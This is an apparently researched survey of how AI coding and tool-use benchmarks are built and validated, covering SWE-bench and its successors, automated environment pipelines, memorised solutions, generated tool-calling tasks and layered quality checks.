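In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, scored only 1.96%. Some of the failures were due to flaws in the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many issues were too vague and some tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024 the company had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard version. Other researchers used the same method to build new versions. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, lists versions for Java, for issues with screenshots and for larger new features.

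### Building environments automatically

The slowest step is getting old code to run. A project from 2021 may need libraries from 2021, and its instructions may not list the versions. People set up the environments for SWE-bench by hand, and for a similar dataset, SWE-Gym, this took more than 200 hours. Two pipelines from 2025 use language models for this work. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) aimed for a very large collection in *SWE-rebench* that could also serve as training data, while Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) built a smaller benchmark, SWE-bench-Live, in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*

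| | SWE-rebench | SWE-bench-Live |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | About 450,000 pull requests from over 30,000 Python projects | Pull requests from 2,609 popular Python projects |
| Installation | A model writes a recipe and a script runs it | An agent works at a command line until the tests run |
| Environments | Usually shared by tasks from the same minor version of a project | One for each task |
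| First release | 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects | 1,319 tasks from 93 projects |

In SWE-rebench, simple filters first cut the pull requests to about 153,400. Qwen2.5-72B then reads files such as the project's README and writes up to three installation recipes. If the installation or the tests fail, the model reads the error log and revises the recipe. This produces a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of projects. The projects that drop out probably include many with unusual or complicated installations, so the remaining tasks aren't a random sample of Python work. Badertdinov and colleagues also tried an agent that could experiment in the environment. It sometimes did better but needed far more computing power.

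SWE-bench-Live uses such an agent, RepoLaunch, which finds the setup files, picks a suitable base system, installs the project and tries to run its tests. A second agent checks the test results and sends failures back for another attempt. To get the right libraries, the pipeline puts a filter between the installer and the public package index, so that the installer can use only versions released by the date of the code. Zhang and colleagues then run the tests several times and keep only tasks with consistent results, since some tests pass or fail at random.

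Neither pipeline has engineers review its tasks, as SWE-bench Verified did. Badertdinov and colleagues tried to approximate that review by training a model on the engineers' labels. On 413 held-out examples, the model predicted whether the tests were sound with 67% accuracy, compared with 56% for always giving the more common label. It predicted whether the issue was clear with 79% accuracy, no better than always giving the more common label. They publish these predictions with the tasks so that users can filter on them, but a filter this weak will let many bad tasks through.

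Once the pipeline exists, new tasks are cheap. *SWE-Factory* (2025) reports that a similar system for four programming languages produced 269 valid tasks from 671 issues at an average cost of $0.045 each. Within a month of its release, SWE-bench-Live (2025) had grown to 1,565 tasks drawn from 164 projects. The *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) had 860 tasks in June 2026 and adds a new set every month, and *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) extends the collection beyond Python.

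### Tests written for one particular fix

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models' limitations caused the remaining failures. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one.

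They found serious faults in 59.4% of these 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that weren't mentioned in the issue, and another 5.1% had other problems. These shares overstate the fault rate for the whole benchmark because they cover only tasks that o3 found hard. Still, the 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of all 500. If no model could solve them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

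A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows the first fault. The issue is a request for diagrams that take account of Python's type hints. The developers' fix happened to include a new function named `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name. An agent that produces correct diagrams with a differently named function fails because the test file can't load.

If a test calls a function that the fix introduces, it fails before the fix because the function doesn't exist, and passes afterwards. The pipeline selects tests with exactly this pattern, so it can't detect such cases. *SWE-Factory* calls them "error2pass" and recommends excluding them, since they can make models look weaker than they are. Zhang and colleagues explicitly count an error before the fix as a failure, so SWE-bench-Live can contain such cases.

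The second fault affects a task from the mathematics library SymPy. The issue is about a function for solving xⁿ = a (mod p) that misses the root x = 0 when p divides a. The pull request fixed this along with two other issues, and also made the function work when the modulus isn't prime. The tests cover all of these changes, so an agent that fixes only the reported bug will fail. SWE-rebench would have dropped this task, because one of its filters removes pull requests linked to several issues. No equally simple filter exists for the pylint case.

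These faults lower scores. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* that removing the tasks flagged by their automated audit raises models' average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%.

### Solutions that models may have memorised

The other weakness pushes scores up, because the issues, fixes and tests are all public and developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue doesn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 and the conclusion that hidden tests would check for it.

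OpenAI then looked for memorised solutions more systematically. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to get another model to reveal what it remembered. A judge model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models under examination reproduced parts of some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 gave the exact two-line fix for the Django login issue after seeing a short piece of its description.
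- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word from the part of an astronomy library that the developers had changed.
- Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and fix from little more than its identification number.

OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized, so these examples can't be used to estimate how much memorization inflated the scores. They do illustrate why the two weaknesses are worse together. A test that requires the name `get_annotation` is unfair to a model that has to work from the issue, but easy for one that has memorized the fix. Higher scores on such tasks may therefore reflect more exposure to the benchmark rather than better programming.

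To avoid testing models on issues they had trained on, Jimenez and colleagues suggested in 2023 using issues newer than the models' training data. SWE-rebench does this by recording when each issue and pull request appeared. Its leaderboard marks any result that includes issues from before the model's release. This protection is temporary because later models can train on the fixes, so new tasks must keep being added.

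Models score much lower on the newer benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 43.20% on SWE-bench Verified but 19.25% on SWE-bench-Live. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 21.3% on SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025.

These gaps cannot be attributed to memorisation alone, because the tasks differ in other ways too. Engineers had removed many unclear and unfair tasks from Verified, but nobody did the same for the new ones. Badertdinov and colleagues warn that some of their tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone, which would lower scores even without memorisation. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the agent resolved 22.96% of new issues from projects that SWE-bench had used and 18.89% of new issues from other projects. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that agents have adapted too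 closely to SWE-bench's projects. But the first group has only 216 tasks and the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so a gap of 4 could easily be chance. The study also found no clear relation between an issue's date and the agent's success, although all of its issues date from 2024 or later.

New tasks don't fix the first weakness. A developer who fixed a bug last month wrote tests for that particular fix, just as pylint's developers did, so an agent can still fail for choosing another function name. After OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, partly because models had memorised much less of it. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after finding many tasks with overly strict tests and incomplete descriptions. It now favours tasks that experienced developers write specifically for testing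 models, although this loses much of the saving that made conversion attractive.

### Work files become office tasks

Office work rarely comes with tests. In principle, two versions of the same file could replace them, with last year's budget as the starting state and the revised budget as the reference answer. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WorkBorne*, adopt the idea of a before and an after, but they pair different files from the web. They describe a task as

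T = (p, A_in, A_out, r),

where p is a persona (the kind of person doing the work), A_in the files that person starts with, A_out some files that show what a good result could look like, and r the work that leads from one to the other. The team at Tencent and two universities built the tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 in the following steps:

1. Start from a "skill", a written guide that teaches an agent one kind of work. A search agent downloads real files that someone doing this work might use together.
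2. Choose a suitable persona, then select separate sets of input and output files.
3. Work out a task that connects the two sets. A validation agent rejects or revises it if the files don't support the task or if copying a file would be enough.
4. Write the request, set up the folder and draw up a checklist for grading. Remove anything from the output files that would give the solution away.

In one example, the input is a library that decides when a learner should review each flashcard, and the output file is a simple flashcard app. The persona is an engineer in educational technology, and the task is to build the library's scheduling method into the app. The source doesn't contain the finished product, so the output file is a guide to the result, not a reference answer. Much of the work is still programming. Source code makes up 40% of the files, although nearly every task also includes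 documents.

The pipeline produced 7,882 tasks from 1,061 skills. An average task folder holds 350 files, and 98.8% of all files are unaltered downloads. Zhou and colleagues compared the pipeline with two simpler methods to find out how much the pairing of files contributes. "Instruction-first" has a model write the request and then create an environment to match. "Input-only" downloads real files and has a model write a request about them. They picked 50 skills at random and took one task per skill from each method, 150 tasks in all. Two experts rated each task's request and starting files from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them.

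| Average rating | WorkBorne | Input-only | Instruction-first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complexity | 4.21 | 2.94 | 2.61 |
| Realism and coherence of the files | 4.46 | 4.17 | 2.84 |
| Match between request and files | 4.35 | 3.71 | 4.08 |

Real files account for most of the gain in realism, but they barely make the tasks more complex. A model that sees only input files tends to ask for something easy, such as a summary. Adding an example of the result raises complexity by more than a point. A larger comparison, with 1,000 tasks per method, had similar results. Successful runs took an average of 26 turns with instruction-first, 28 with input-only and 45 with WorkBorne.

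The ratings are less informative about the smaller differences, because Zhou and colleagues don't report how much the scores varied or how often the two experts agreed. The experts may also have recognised some methods, since instruction-first folders contain about 11 files and the others hundreds. More importantly, nobody rated whether the tasks could be solved. The experts gave WorkBorne's grading checklists an average of 4.35, but reading a checklist is a weaker test than using it to grade good and bad work.

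WorkBorne has no equivalent of running the developers' fix to show that a task can be solved, and its instructions tell the model not to build a reference solution. The evidence that tasks are solvable comes from about 24,000 attempts by another model, Kimi K3. The team kept 15,485 of these after removing technical failures and runs that scored below 8 out of 10. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the runs using checklists it had written itself. This is a reasonable way to collect training data, which was the purpose, because an unsolvable task yields no successful run. In a benchmark, the same task would count as a failure for every agent.

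*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) is an office benchmark with a more cautious design and far fewer tasks. Its open release has 50 tasks. The builders expanded 20 from outlines of real office workflows and reconstructed 30 from specifications. Before release, they ran the grader on saved submissions to check that it covered the requirements and didn't penalise good work that took an unexpected form. The same check on SWE-bench, using several independent correct fixes for each issue, could have exposed the faulty pylint test before anyone used it to compare models.

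## How are test cases written when only the tools exist?

A company that has just connected an agent to its own tools may have no old requests to convert, only descriptions of what the tools do. Some pipelines use these descriptions to write a request first, then search for tool calls that satisfy it. Others choose the calls first and then write a request that needs them, which makes the correct answer easier to know but can make the request sound unnatural. Developers use both methods to produce training data as well as tests.

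### ToolBench starts with the request

Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, built ToolBench mainly to train an open model to use tools, though it also has a test set. They collected 53,190 web APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, and kept 16,464 after removing unreliable ones. ChatGPT did most of the remaining work:

1. The pipeline samples a few APIs. For requests that need several tools, it takes two to five tools from the same category or collection, because a random draw from the whole marketplace rarely fits into one natural request.
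2. ChatGPT reads the documentation and three examples by human experts. It then writes requests and lists the APIs that each one needs. The pipeline discards requests that list an API outside the sample.
3. ChatGPT tries to solve each request by calling the real APIs. It uses depth-first search, which means that it follows one line of calls and, if that fails, goes back and tries another.
4. The pipeline keeps the request if the search finds a solution.

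A search for solutions to nearly 200,000 requests produced 126,486 request-solution pairs. Writing the requests first doesn't guarantee that each one has a solution. Qin and colleagues didn't set a reference sequence of API calls for each test request, because API results change over time and a request can have many valid solutions. They therefore also used ChatGPT to grade the agents. It agreed with human annotators on 87.1% of pass-or-fail verdicts.

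*StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the ToolBench experiments months later and got lower scores than the published ones. Many of the APIs had stopped working or refused access, and only 44.4% of calls succeeded.

The grading was also unstable. ToolBench's grader first classified each task as solvable or unsolvable, and any task labeled unsolvable counted as a pass whatever the agent did. On the same 200 tasks, GPT-3.5 solved 19 with simple step-by-step reasoning and 17 with depth-first search, yet the pass rates were 33% and 50.5%. Most of the difference came from the grader, which labeled 23 tasks unsolvable in one run and 68 in the other.

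StableToolBench is only for testing and uses a fixed set of tasks. Three models voted on which of the original 1,100 tasks were solvable, and 765 remained. When an agent makes a call, the test software looks for a stored response. If there is none, it tries the real API, and if that fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a plausible response from the documentation and up to five real examples. This makes scores repeatable. But some responses are invented, so the grader can judge only whether the agent used them sensibly.

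### TaskBench starts with the calls

The benchmark *TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) reverses the order by starting with a tool graph, which has a node for each tool and an edge between two tools if one can follow the other. For AI models and multimedia tools, an edge means that one tool's output has the right type to be the next tool's input. For example, a speech-to-text tool can feed a translator but not an image editor.

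In the graph for everyday services such as shopping and web search, an edge means only that one call may come after another. The graph has 40 tools and 1,560 edges, one for every possible ordered pair (40 × 39), so it doesn't rule out any order of calls.

Shen and colleagues call their method "back-instruct". The pipeline draws up to ten connected tools from the graph, arranged as a single tool, a chain or a branching structure. GPT-4 receives the tools and their edges and writes a request that needs them. It then rereads the request and fills in the arguments of each call. A model or a simple rule compares the tools and edges in the result with the original set and discards the case if they differ.

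This final comparison can't show whether the original set made sense. One request is for articles about climate change, an analysis of their sentiment, and a translation of the non-English ones. The reference includes all the necessary tools, but after running a text search and passing the articles to the sentiment tool, it passes the sentiment result to the translator instead of the non-English articles.

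Reviewers found faults in 18 of 148 sampled cases (12%), which is consistent with a true rate of about 8% to 18%. TaskBench grades an agent by comparing its planned calls with the reference, without running them, so an agent that plans the translation correctly loses points.

### Choosing better connections

With more tools, people can no longer draw the graph by hand. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniToolBench*, another benchmark for testing, had a language model decide whether each pair of tools belongs together. Their pipeline doesn't take a plain yes or no. It reads the scores ℓ_yes and ℓ_no that the model assigns to the two words and converts them into a probability:

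P(edge) = exp(ℓ_yes/T) / (exp(ℓ_yes/T) + exp(ℓ_no/T)).

The constant T adjusts the probabilities to better match how often the edges are right. A beam search then extends paths through the graph one edge at a time and keeps only those with the highest total confidence. This is meant to avoid combinations of tools that no sensible request could need.

For the AI models, 81% of the predicted edges matched TaskBench's graph, compared with 85% for the multimedia tools. For everyday services, 99% matched, but always answering yes would have scored 100% on that graph.

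Adding up the confidences can also favor a path with one weak edge. A path with edges of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.30 has a total of 2.28, while one with three edges of 0.75 has a total of 2.25. If the edges are independent, the chance that all three are right is only 29% for the first path and 42% for the second. Multiplying the confidences would have picked the second path.

The search also covers the graph unevenly. In the full collection of 197 tools, the sampled paths include 92% of the tool types but fewer than half of the connection types. Guo, Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with random sampling, so it isn't clear how many mismatched requests the method prevents.

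*Firefly* (2026) provides better evidence that some kind of graph helps. Lu, Wang and colleagues first let a model explore nearly 1,000 real tools without one. The model's successive calls were unrelated, and essentially all the resulting tasks needed only a single lookup. With a graph to guide the exploration, the pipeline produced 5,144 tasks, mainly for training but with a held-out test set.

*Firefly* also runs the calls before it writes the request. The model explores live tools, and the pipeline records every result. A model then picks some of the calls and writes a task whose answer is in the recorded results. This guarantees that the tools returned the answer, but not that the request describes the calls well or allows only one answer. An LLM judge checks for such problems and removes about half of the candidates. *Firefly* tests the graph's edges only when the model follows them,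 whereas *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) describes a graph of 2,318 public APIs that keeps only the edges that execute successfully.

Because live tool results change, Firefly replays recorded results during tests. If an agent's call is close to a recorded one, a model may adapt the stored response. If the call is too different, the agent gets an error, which happened to 34.7% of calls in the evaluations. Many of those calls were probably mistakes, but an agent that found another valid way to do the task would get the same error.

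### From three tools to one request

DiGiT-TC, by Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*, produces training data from tool descriptions alone. It needs no working tools, which suits companies that don't want a model to touch their live systems. The following example extends one of theirs with a text message. A model first drafts some calls, in which `$2` stands for the result of call 2:

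```
$1  get_movie_genre(title="The Avant-Garde Experiment")
$2  check_movie_showtimes(title="The Avant-Garde Experiment")
$3  book_movie_tickets(title="The Avant-Garde Experiment",
                       show_time=$2.showtimes[0])
$4  send_sms(phone="555-0142", content=$3.confirmation)
```

The pipeline turns this draft into a test case as follows:

1. **Prune.** It treats the references between calls as the edges of a graph and keeps the largest connected part. No other call uses the film's genre, so call 1 disappears and three tools remain.
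2. **Hide.** It randomly chooses some calls that the request shouldn't mention. These must be calls whose results a later call needs. Here it hides the check of showtimes.
3. **Write.** A model writes a request for the remaining calls: "Book me a ticket for The Avant-Garde Experiment and text the confirmation to 555-0142."
4. **Translate back.** A model reads the request and the tool descriptions and writes a new call sequence. The pipeline keeps the case only if all the details in the original calls, here the title and the phone number, appear again.

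If the request had left out the phone number, the new calls would lack it too, and the pipeline would drop the case. For the cases it keeps, the pipeline replaces the original sequence with the new one as the reference, so the reference comes from interpreting the request. Another filter uses rank correlation to remove requests that just retell the calls in order.

Back-translation doesn't catch every omission. The original sequence of calls books the first showing, but the request doesn't specify a showing. Crouse and colleagues' own example has the same gap. The version that mentions both steps includes "the first showtime you find", but the version with a hidden step doesn't. An agent that asked the user to choose a time would be acting sensibly but departing from the reference. The check misses this because the calls take the time from an earlier result, so the request doesn't have to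 supply it.

The evidence that back-translation helps is indirect, because Crouse and colleagues measured how well the data trained a model, not how many requests matched their calls. With 2,000 training examples, the model scored 28.5% on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a common tool-calling benchmark, compared with 25.4% without back-translation. The category scores are consistent with 200 test cases in each of four categories. With that many cases, the gap would be about 1.4 standard errors if the two results were independent, so the improvement could be due to chance.

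### FuncBenchGen: a hidden graph with known values

A program can avoid all mismatches by inventing the tools and the answer together. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) presents FuncBenchGen, which works this way. It generates new tests for each evaluation, so no model can have memorised them.

The program first creates a graph in which each node is a function and each edge carries a value from one function to the next. It then gives every value a random three-digit number, so the correct answer is set before any model sees the task. The agent receives some starting values, a list of functions with names like `func_yep`, and the name of the value to find. It doesn't see the graph and has to infer the order of the calls from the types of the inputs and outputs. A function returns its correct value only if all its inputs are correct. Otherwise it returns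 a random wrong number without an error message.

The designer sets the number of functions the solution needs, the length of the longest chain among them (the depth), and the numbers of connected and disconnected distractors. A connected distractor accepts a value from the solution but doesn't help complete it, while a disconnected one is unrelated to the solution.

These are the success rates, averaged over different depths and numbers of distractors:

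| Model | 5 functions needed | 10 functions needed | 20 functions needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.5% | 13.8% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 | 11.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the pattern matters more than the exact scores. Maekawa and colleagues read the decline as a sign of limited planning depth, but much of it could be errors adding up. An agent that gets each call right 91% of the time, independently, would succeed on 62% of tasks with 5 calls, 39% with 10 and 15% with 20. These rates are close to GPT-5's results for the longer tasks.

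Comparing tasks of equal size gives better evidence that planning matters. With 10 functions, GPT-5 solved nearly 90% of tasks when the depth was 1, but fewer than 30% when it was between 4 and 8. Connected distractors also lowered most models' performance more than disconnected ones did, and GPT-5 did slightly better with disconnected distractors than with none.

The models almost never called a nonexistent function or passed the wrong number of inputs. In 67% to 81% of the errors, depending on the model, they used a value they hadn't yet obtained. Maekawa and colleagues then changed the functions so that each response also repeated all the values found so far. On tasks with five functions and connected distractors, this raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.5% to 81.3%. The design implies 80 runs in each condition, so successes rose from 50 to 65, which is unlikely to be chance. Two of the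 other models gained little or got slightly worse.

It is less certain how far these results apply to real tools. An agent can use general knowledge to work out that it should search for flights before booking one, but a name like `func_yep` doesn't indicate when to call the function. Real software also often rejects bad input, whereas FuncBenchGen returns a number that looks as valid as any other.

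### τ²-bench: phone problems built from parts

The telecom part of *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), also built for testing, combines a program's guarantees with a believable situation. A simulated customer has a problem with a phone, and the agent has to talk them through the repair. The agent can change the customer's account, but only the customer can operate the phone.

Each small problem has three parts, all of them function calls:

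| Part | Purpose | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initialisation | Creates the fault | `set_airplane_mode(True)` |
| Solution | Repairs it | `toggle_airplane_mode()` |
| Assertion | Checks the result | `assert_service_status("connected")` |

The designers sorted the problems into 15 groups, putting problems that exclude each other in the same group. The generator takes at most one problem from each group and joins their function calls. If group i contains kᵢ problems, this allows (k₁ + 1)(k₂ + 1)… − 1 combinations. For example, three groups with one, two and three problems would give 2 × 3 × 4 − 1 = 23 tasks. The telecom generator produced 2,285 tasks, from which Barres and colleagues chose 114 with a balanced range of difficulty.

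For each task, a program creates the faults, applies the solution and confirms that all assertions hold. It also confirms that at least one assertion fails until the last repair is made. SWE-bench similarly runs its tests before and after a fix. But the telecom assertions check for what the customer wants, a working phone, rather than how one developer wrote the repair, so the agent can pass with a different sequence of calls.

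The customer's tools also make the simulation more reliable. If the agent asks about the signal, the simulated customer can check the mock phone instead of making up a reply. Annotators found errors by the simulated customer in 16% of 50 telecom conversations, compared with 40% of shop conversations and 47% of airline conversations. Errors serious enough to prevent success occurred in 6% of telecom, 12% of shop and 13% of airline conversations.

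According to *MAD-OPD* (2026), the benchmark's latest release includes more than 75 fixes to shop and airline tasks but leaves the telecom part unchanged. This could be because generated tasks contain fewer mistakes, or because people have examined them less closely. The generator can only recombine what its designers put in. All 2,285 tasks draw on the same 15 groups, so none of them includes a kind of fault that the designers didn't think of.

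### Synthetic tools

Some pipelines invent the tools as well. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) starts from 100 fields such as finance and healthcare. A model divides each field into narrower areas, lists typical tasks in each and designs tools for them. The collection, intended mainly for training, has 73,883 tools and 79,925 tasks. Each tool comes with a small task and a known correct call, and the pipeline combines these into longer tasks.

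A language model simulates the tools, which have no working code. A program first checks the format of each call, and the model then responds using a description of the current situation. If all seats on a flight are taken, for example, it should refuse the booking. When a valid call doesn't concern anything in the description, the model only has to produce a realistic response. A tool for calculating option prices with the Black–Scholes formula may therefore return a plausible but wrong price.

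Castellani and colleagues audited the simulator in several ways:

- Of 200 responses that people checked, 94% were correct. These included calls with deliberate mistakes and calls that required a new response.
- Of 498 responses with a known right answer, 98% were correct.
- On 20 tools from another benchmark that do have working code, the simulator matched the code in 151 of 161 calls, or 94%.

They also used an LLM judge to test the tools, which cut the collection from 85,447 to its final size. A long task needs many correct responses, and at 94% accuracy, ten in a row are all correct only 54% of the time if errors are independent. A few bad responses among thousands may do little harm in training, but in a test each one could fail an agent that did nothing wrong.

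*ToolSpace* (2026) notes that tools simulated by a model are prone to made-up results and inconsistent states. Working code can contain bugs, but it avoids this problem by storing the state in a database. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) describes a pipeline in which Gemini 3.1 Pro writes whole apps in Python, with databases and functions that read or change them. The database for a shopping app, for example, would need products, customers, carts and orders.

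Neither kind of synthetic tool tests how agents cope with the variety of real services around the world. The International Tool Calling dataset by Zhang and Zhu has 17,540 tasks for 3,571 real APIs and covers 40 countries. They present it as a benchmark but also trained models on it, and those models improved most on non-English requests. Real APIs can change or disappear, as ToolBench's did, so scores on such a dataset may be hard to reproduce.

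### Guaranteed answers and natural requests

A pipeline can guarantee more if its tools work, but how much that matters depends on what the dataset is for.

| Dataset | Built for | Tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ToolBench | Training, with a test set | Real web APIs |
| StableToolBench | Testing | Stored, real or simulated responses |
| TaskBench, UniToolBench | Testing | Descriptions only |
| DiGiT-TC | Training | Descriptions, with simulated results |
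| Firefly | Training, with a test set | Real tools, then mostly recorded results |
| FuncBenchGen | Testing | Working functions without real-world meaning |
| τ²-bench telecom | Testing | Working code for a phone and customer accounts |
| SynthTools | Training | Invented tools that a model plays |
| International Tool Calling | Testing and training | Real APIs |

One might expect requests to sound less natural when the pipeline fixes the calls first. Shen and colleagues found the opposite when three experts rated 50 samples from 1 to 5:

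| How GPT-4 wrote the case | Naturalness | Complexity | Match between request and calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From connected tools, with edges | 3.89 | 4.01 | 3.66 |
| From the same tools, without edges | 3.44 | 3.27 | 3.62 |
| Choosing the tools itself | 2.18 | 2.01 | 3.64 |

The graph made requests more natural and more complex, but it hardly changed how well they matched their calls. Good connections help the model come up with a sensible scenario, but it can still fill in a wrong argument afterwards, so a separate check such as back-translation remains necessary.

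Natural requests can also be too easy. Experts gave UniToolBench's requests 4.45 for naturalness but only 2.12 for complexity, while an LLM judge rated their complexity at 3.97. In one example, the user wants a pizza delivered to an address, a taxi to the same address and a text message saying both are on their way. The user states all three steps and almost every argument, so the agent has little to work out. Hiding some of the steps, as DiGiT-TC does, makes a request harder and more like ordinary speech. When the training data had no hidden steps, the BFCL score fell from 28.5% to 24.5%. But hiding a step also created the ambiguity about the film's showtime.

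The telecom tasks largely avoid this conflict because a customer can say "my mobile data doesn't work" without knowing the cause. The complaint is natural, and the program that created the faults can still check whether they are gone. This works well for repairs, where success means restoring a known state. It would be much harder for a request such as "find me a nice hotel near the conference", where the right answer depends on what the user would like.

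## Which checks keep a generated test case correct?

A generated test case can have a broken tool, a request that lacks a necessary detail, a wrong reference answer or a grader that passes bad work. No single check finds all of these, so most pipelines run several and discard or repair the cases that fail.

### Errors in unchecked data

*Quality Matters* (Iskander, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) measured how often errors occurred in two popular training sets, ToolBench and ToolAlpaca. ToolBench's pipeline didn't check whether ChatGPT's solutions were right. ToolAlpaca is a smaller set that ChatGPT wrote for tools with cleaner documentation, and most of its requests need only one tool.

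| Criterion | Example of a fault | ToolBench | ToolAlpaca |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specificity: the request contains every necessary detail | It asks about "a famous actor" without naming one | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Coherence: the parts of the request belong together | It combines a film night with programming languages | 22.1% | 4.1% |
| Solvability: the tools can do what the user wants | It asks for a new email address, but the tools can only list domains and read messages | 18.2% | 12.7% |
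| Parameter alignment: the arguments follow from the request | The call contains "San Francisco", but the request names no place | 47.9% | 33.1% |
| Sufficiency: the calls cover the whole request | One part of the request has no call | 33.6% | 13.6% |
| Minimality: there are no unnecessary calls | The same search appears twice | 45.1% | 15.9% |
| At least one fault | | 84.0% | 44.8% |

GPT-3.5 made these judgements, and the team compared them with 50 hand-labelled examples from each dataset. On ToolBench, 89% of the examples the model flagged were faulty, and it found 95% of the faulty ones. The figures for ToolAlpaca were 74% and 90%. Multiplying the share of examples flagged by the first figure and dividing by the second gives corrected error rates of about 79% for ToolBench and 37% for ToolAlpaca. These estimates are rough because so few examples were labelled by hand. The criteria are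 also strict, since they count an odd combination of requests or a superfluous call as a fault, though neither makes an answer wrong. But an invented argument usually does, and that was the most common fault in both datasets.

The team then trained a small model, LLaMA-7B, on different selections from ToolBench. The model passed 35% of the test requests after training on 10,000 random examples, 52% after training on 10,000 examples that met all six criteria, and 45% after training on the full set of 73,000. On ToolAlpaca, training on 2,000 filtered examples worked about as well as training on all 4,200 (54% and 56%), but that test had only 100 requests, too few to detect a modest difference.

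Some of ToolBench's test requests were also faulty. Iskander and colleagues reviewed 674 of them by hand, rewrote some of the faulty ones and discarded the rest, which removed more than a third of the requests and left 420.

### Format and schema checks

The easiest check to run is a program that confirms that a test case has the required structure. Every tool in the reference call sequence must exist, and its arguments must have the right names and types. If a call to change a flight lacks the payment method, the program rejects it. A call with the wrong date passes, because the program doesn't check whether the date is correct.

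Strong models rarely fail this check. Iskander and colleagues left it out of their criteria because they found no such errors in data from ChatGPT. It is still worth running first because it removes cases that could never work before the later checks.

Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024) built this order into *APIGen*, a pipeline for training data that became an early model of layered filtering. It has three stages:

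1. **Format.** A program checks the structure of the request and the calls.
2. **Execution.** The pipeline runs the calls and drops any case that produces an error.
3. **Meaning.** A language model reads the request, the calls and their results, and decides whether the results answer the request.

The share of candidates that pass depends heavily on the model that writes them. Of 40,000 candidates from DeepSeek-V2-Chat, 84% passed all three stages, compared with 34% of those from the smaller DeepSeek-Coder-33B. Most of the smaller model's rejected candidates failed at the execution stage.

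### Execution checks

Execution checks can be weak or strong. A weak check, as in APIGen, only requires that the calls run without an error. It finds broken tools and impossible arguments but misses valid calls that do the wrong thing, such as a flight search for the wrong city. A strong check compares the result with an answer the pipeline already has from another source, as Live API-Bench does with the original SQL query. It also finds wrong calls, provided that answer is right.

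*The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes ProEvolve, a pipeline that checks generated code by running it. ProEvolve starts with the tools of an online shop or an airline and has a coding agent produce new versions of them. One version adds a capability, the next adds shortcuts, and the last removes some tools. Each version comes with unit tests, short programs that call a piece of code and compare its output with the expected result.

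Of 7,315 unit tests for the shop, 810 failed, but only 48 of those failures (6%) came from a broken tool. A second breakdown in the same paper puts that share at 10%. In one version, the code used a date function without importing it, which made 36 tests fail. Another 470 failures concerned unusual inputs, and the remaining 292 came from errors in the tests themselves. One test, for example, tried to create a "morning" delivery slot in a shop whose only slots were standard, express, weekend and holiday. The team rejected only the versions with broken tools, 6 of 150 for the shop and 2 of 15 for the airline. Rejecting every version with a failed test would also have discarded versions whose tools worked but whose tests were wrong.

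### Running the reference solution to full marks

An execution check tests only the calls. A more complete check runs the whole reference solution through the real grader and requires a perfect score. This catches missing files, environments that don't start and graders that reject the solution they are based on.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, make this the first of three conditions for including a task. Their benchmark has 77 command-line tasks, and an agent gets three hours for each. In 30 of the new tasks, the agent has to rebuild a scientific program from examples of its behaviour. The pipeline takes a working program, such as a simulation of how sound travels through a room, and runs it with different settings. It shows the agent six of the results and keeps three for grading. The conditions are:

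- The reference solution runs reproducibly and gets full marks on all the hidden cases.
- The files that the agent receives are incomplete enough that copying or a trivial change won't solve the task.
- A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compares the instructions with the grader. The instructions must contain enough information to pass without giving away the hidden answers.

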